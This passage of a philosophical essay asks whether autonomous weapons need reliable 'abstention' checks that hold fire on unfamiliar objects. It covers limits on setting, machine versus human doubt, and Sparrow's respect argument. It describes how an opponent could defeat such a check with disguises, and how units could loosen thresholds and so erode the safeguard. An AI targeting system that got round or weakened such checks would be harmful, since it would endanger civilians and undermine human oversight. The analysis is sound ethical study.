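This is a convincing reason not to require reliable abstention of every autonomous weapon in every attack. But the example works because the attacker knows how the drone fails. The estimate of three to five deaths exists because somebody has already discovered the problem with mops and telephones, and there is no such estimate for objects that nobody has thought of. The building also limits the harm, because a drone that stays inside can't kill more people than the bomb would, whatever it meets there. If the drone searched a whole district instead, the only limit would be its ammunition.

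Wood accepts much of this. He writes that a weapon without limits on time and area could endanger large regions, and that a commander must ask whether it is predictable enough for the mission. His reasoning also supports adding a check where one works. The duty to keep civilian harm as low as feasible is a reason to choose the drone over the bomb, and it is also a reason to choose a drone that spares people carrying mops.

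When fighters wear no uniform, Wood's own rule is a kind of abstention, because people who can't tell whether someone is a fighter should often withhold fire until that person does something violent. Wood thinks software can recognise some such acts, for example aiming a weapon at friendly troops, and that attacks based on positive identification are unlikely to hit protected people. But if the drone in Urban HQ mistakes a mop for a rifle, a cleaner who swings the mop could appear to be aiming a rifle, so the rule protects her only if something catches the misidentification of the mop.

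Mines are a harder comparison for defenders of autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel mine kills whoever triggers it and can't abstain. A mine that sometimes abstained would be better, but that doesn't show that either is acceptable. Sparrow remarks that the analogy may make people more uncomfortable with mines than comfortable with robots, and most states have joined a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

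A shell differs from a mine because a person chooses where it will land, usually shortly before it lands. The gunner or an observer can look at the place and decide not to fire, so the shell itself doesn't need to be able to abstain. When a weapon selects its target an hour after launch, nobody is there to make that decision, as with a mine, so something else has to make it.

### An empty sea and a city

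Limits on place, time and type of target can sometimes prevent wrongful attacks without reliable abstention. Sparrow considers such limits the best answer to worries about discrimination. There are few civilian targets in anti-submarine warfare, and tanks and self-propelled artillery mostly look different from civilian vehicles to a camera, radar or heat sensor. Conroy likewise thinks autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and gives the close-in guns that defend ships as an example. An OOD check is not needed to protect anyone if the area contains nothing the weapon could wrongly attack.

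The table shows how the required reliability changes with the setting. All the inputs are invented, including the assumptions that the classifier mistakes 10 percent of civilian objects for targets and that the force will tolerate one wrongful engagement in 100 missions. The last column shows how many independent misclassifications of this kind the check would have to stop in a row to demonstrate the required rate with 95 percent confidence.

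| Setting | Civilian objects examined per mission | Mistaken for targets | Share the check must stop | Successful stops needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, after a warning to shipping | 0.1 | 0.01 | None | None |
| Coastal shipping lane | 10 | 1 | 99% | 299 |
| City | 1,000 | 100 | 99.99% | About 30,000 |

On the open sea, the weapon meets the standard without any check, so abstention isn't a precondition there. The commander instead needs good evidence that only one mission in ten will meet a civilian vessel. If fishing boats ignore the warning and each mission meets ten of them, the weapon needs as reliable a check on the open sea as in the shipping lane.

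The published experiments fall far short of the standard needed in the city, as their checks often missed a third or more of the unfamiliar objects that resembled known ones. This would still be true if the invented inputs were wrong by a factor of ten. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that current proposals would extend AI-based targeting from tightly limited air defence to ground operations and cities, which are closer to the bottom of the table.

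Even at sea, restricting where a weapon operates doesn't remove every risk. A warship with its guns destroyed, or holed so badly that the whole crew is needed to keep it afloat, is no longer a threat, but it may look the same on radar or a heat sensor as a ship that can still fight. Sparrow considers recognising such cases one of the main remaining obstacles in restricted areas. A familiarity check would be no more use here than with wrecked tanks. A weapon that can't recognise disabled ships might still be acceptable if such ships are rare, but the commander would have to justify that risk separately.

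### Whether a machine's abstention is doubt

A machine that must respond to unfamiliarity seems to need to do what a doubtful soldier does. The philosopher Daniela Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, examines how similar the two are by comparing abstaining classifiers with suspension of judgement, philosophers' term for a neutral attitude to a question that differs from both belief and disbelief.

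People can suspend judgement for two kinds of reason. Sometimes they have a positive reason to stay neutral, as when asked whether a ticket will win a fair lottery. More often they lack enough reason to accept either answer. Schuster finds both kinds in machines. An image's distance from the training data is a positive reason for a classifier to stay neutral, while an ambiguous image only leaves it without enough reason to choose any one label.

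Schuster's comparison depends more on how engineers build abstention into the system. In what she calls attached abstention, a separate component applies a threshold before or after the classifier runs. In merged abstention, "abstain" is one of the classifier's own outputs, and the system learns it together with the ordinary labels. A person who suspends judgement about what an object is responds to that question, whereas an attached threshold tests something else, such as whether the classifier's answer is certain enough. She therefore concludes merged systems are closer to suspended judgement.

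A classifier with a reject class trained on sample outliers is a merged system, but it learns abstention as one more answer, like "husky" or "tank". Its abstention more closely resembles human suspension of judgment if no training image is labeled "abstain" and training penalizes abstaining less than making a mistake. The system then learns from these penalties which cases are too risky to answer.

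By this standard, a weapon doesn't suspend judgement if its OOD check is a separate program added to the classifier. The classifier may already have labelled the harvester a tank with a probability of 0.97 when the check blocks the attack.

However, the design that most resembles human doubt isn't necessarily the safest. A merged system trained only on tanks, troop carriers and trucks learns to abstain where those classes are hard to tell apart, but nothing in its training teaches it to abstain on a harvester. In Schuster's illustration of such a system, which sorts tumours, the system abstains in a band between the malignant and benign cases, so a very unusual tumour could lie far outside the band. Simply measuring how far an image is from the training images is much less like human thought, but could protect the harvester's driver better.

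Moral doubt also involves more than a neutral answer. It requires understanding what it means to kill someone, which applying a threshold does not. A soldier in doubt knows that a mistake would kill somebody, so he has a reason to look again, and he can later explain his choice and take the blame for it. Sparrow argues that ethics is a "realm of meanings", and that no set of rules about which killings count as murder captures why murder is a great evil.

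That may not matter to the driver of the harvester, who only needs the weapon to hold fire, not to understand why. The developers can exercise the moral doubt when they consider what the weapon might mistake for a tank and set the threshold accordingly. The check can then satisfy the argument for the precondition without being capable of doubt, because it applies the developers' decision hours or months later.

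A soldier's doubt is more open-ended, though. Sparrow mentions old tanks that towns put in playgrounds for children to climb on. A soldier who saw a slide and swings beside a tank would wonder why it was there, even if training had never covered playgrounds. An OOD check that examines only the tank would classify it as in-distribution. A check of the whole scene might flag the swings, but it might flag a harmless row of poplars just as strongly.

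### The price of holding fire

Holding fire can also do harm. Suppose a fast object is heading for a ship. It is either a missile that will kill 30 sailors or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, and the ship's gun will destroy whichever it is. If only the number of lives matters, firing is better whenever the chance of a missile is above 6.25 percent. If the alternative is an airliner with 150 people aboard, the threshold rises to 83 percent. Counting lives may be too simple, since sailors accept risks that passengers don't, but many sailors would die if the gun abstained whenever it was unsure.

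There may not be time to refer the decision to a person. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* uses hypersonic missiles to illustrate how the speed of modern warfare removes people from moment-to-moment decisions. People can also make the wrong decision when they do have time. Arkin attributes the Vincennes shootdown to the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief, and argues that robots need not have this habit.

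Unfamiliarity is also a poor reason for a defensive gun to hold fire, because a new type of enemy missile would be unfamiliar too, and may be the most dangerous target the gun is ever used against. Speed and heading are often better evidence of a threat. For such a gun, due care may mainly mean keeping aircraft out of its firing zone and switching it on only when an attack is likely.

Arkin's point that machines don't need to protect themselves has a limit here, because a ship's gun that holds fire can endanger the sailors it defends. An attacking weapon that abstains can also endanger people, if the tank it spares goes on to shell a village. A developer who sets the abstention threshold long before the battle has to guess how many lives will depend on it.

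An opponent can also exploit abstention. The law generally allows camouflage, although disguising a tank as an ambulance is a war crime if its crew then attacks. An army may therefore bolt odd frames to its tanks to make them look unlike anything in the weapon's training data. Suppose the weapon would recognise 20 tanks and its check normally refuses 20 percent of them, leaving 16 to attack. If the frames raise refusals to 60 percent, the weapon will attack only 8. The force could retrain the weapon to recognise the new frames, but the enemy can change them again in an afternoon. It could also loosen the threshold until the weapon attacks 16 tanks again, but then the check will accept more harvesters too. The disguise will have moved some of the danger from enemy soldiers to civilians. The enemy shares the blame for that, but the force that loosened the threshold still owes those civilians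 due care.

Commanders would feel pressure to loosen thresholds even without such tricks. If a check blocks attacks on thirty enemy tanks and three harvesters in a week, the troops those tanks attack will complain, while the harvester drivers may never know that a weapon examined them. Almost all the feedback the commander gets will therefore favour a looser threshold. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people have less opportunity to deliberate when they associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes how targeting software can increase both. If a unit's performance is measured by speed and scale, a check that slows attacks would count against it.

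According to the earlier estimate for the Air Force radar detector, loosening the threshold until the detector refused 5 percent of known vehicles instead of 20 percent would let through more than half of the unfamiliar ones. A unit could loosen it that much in three or four small adjustments, each of which seemed reasonable at the time.

The morally important capacity to abstain therefore belongs partly to the organisation, because a check that passed every test gives little protection if a unit can change its threshold overnight. A force could let only people outside the unit change the threshold, record each change with its reason, and review a sample of the refused images. The weekly report would then include the three harvesters as well as the thirty tanks.

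### The objection that no check is enough

Some critics could accept that reliable abstention is necessary but deny that it would ever be sufficient. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, the idea that war must remain the act of a morally responsible agent who can account for what he has done goes back to the Lieber Code, the rules of war that Abraham Lincoln's government commissioned. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had already asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity.

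A good check would make it a little easier to assign responsibility. Records of the threshold and each score can show who accepted which risk. But if the check passes an object that nobody foresaw, the records may show only that everyone followed the procedure.

Sparrow's later argument concerns respect. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that anything people intentionally do to someone, even in war, must be aimed at that person as a subject. Soldiers can meet this demand while killing one another, because each can consider what makes the other liable to attack. If a weapon makes the decision to attack, nobody has considered the person it kills.

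Sparrow sees a difficulty with this, because the weapon can also be regarded as a tool, which makes the relationship one between the commander and the people the weapon kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is there either, and few people think this alone makes the attack disrespectful. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention, arguing that what counts as disrespect depends partly on what people generally consider disrespectful, as it does with the treatment of corpses. He interprets public hostility to killer robots as expressing a widespread belief that sending a machine to kill people treats them like vermin. He concedes that this is a weaker foundation than many critics of these weapons would like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning them.

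*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), a reply in the same journal, argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory and so can't support a moral distinction. The appeal to convention is also vulnerable because conventions change. Some of the hostility in surveys may come from fear that the machines will malfunction and kill the wrong people, which reliable abstention would address. Surveys would support Sparrow's conclusion only if people still objected to a weapon that makes no mistakes.

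Better abstention won't change the minds of people who accept the respect argument. That argument is mainly about enemy soldiers, whom the weapon may lawfully kill. An ideal check would let the attack go ahead, because the soldiers would be familiar inputs, correctly identified, and valid targets.
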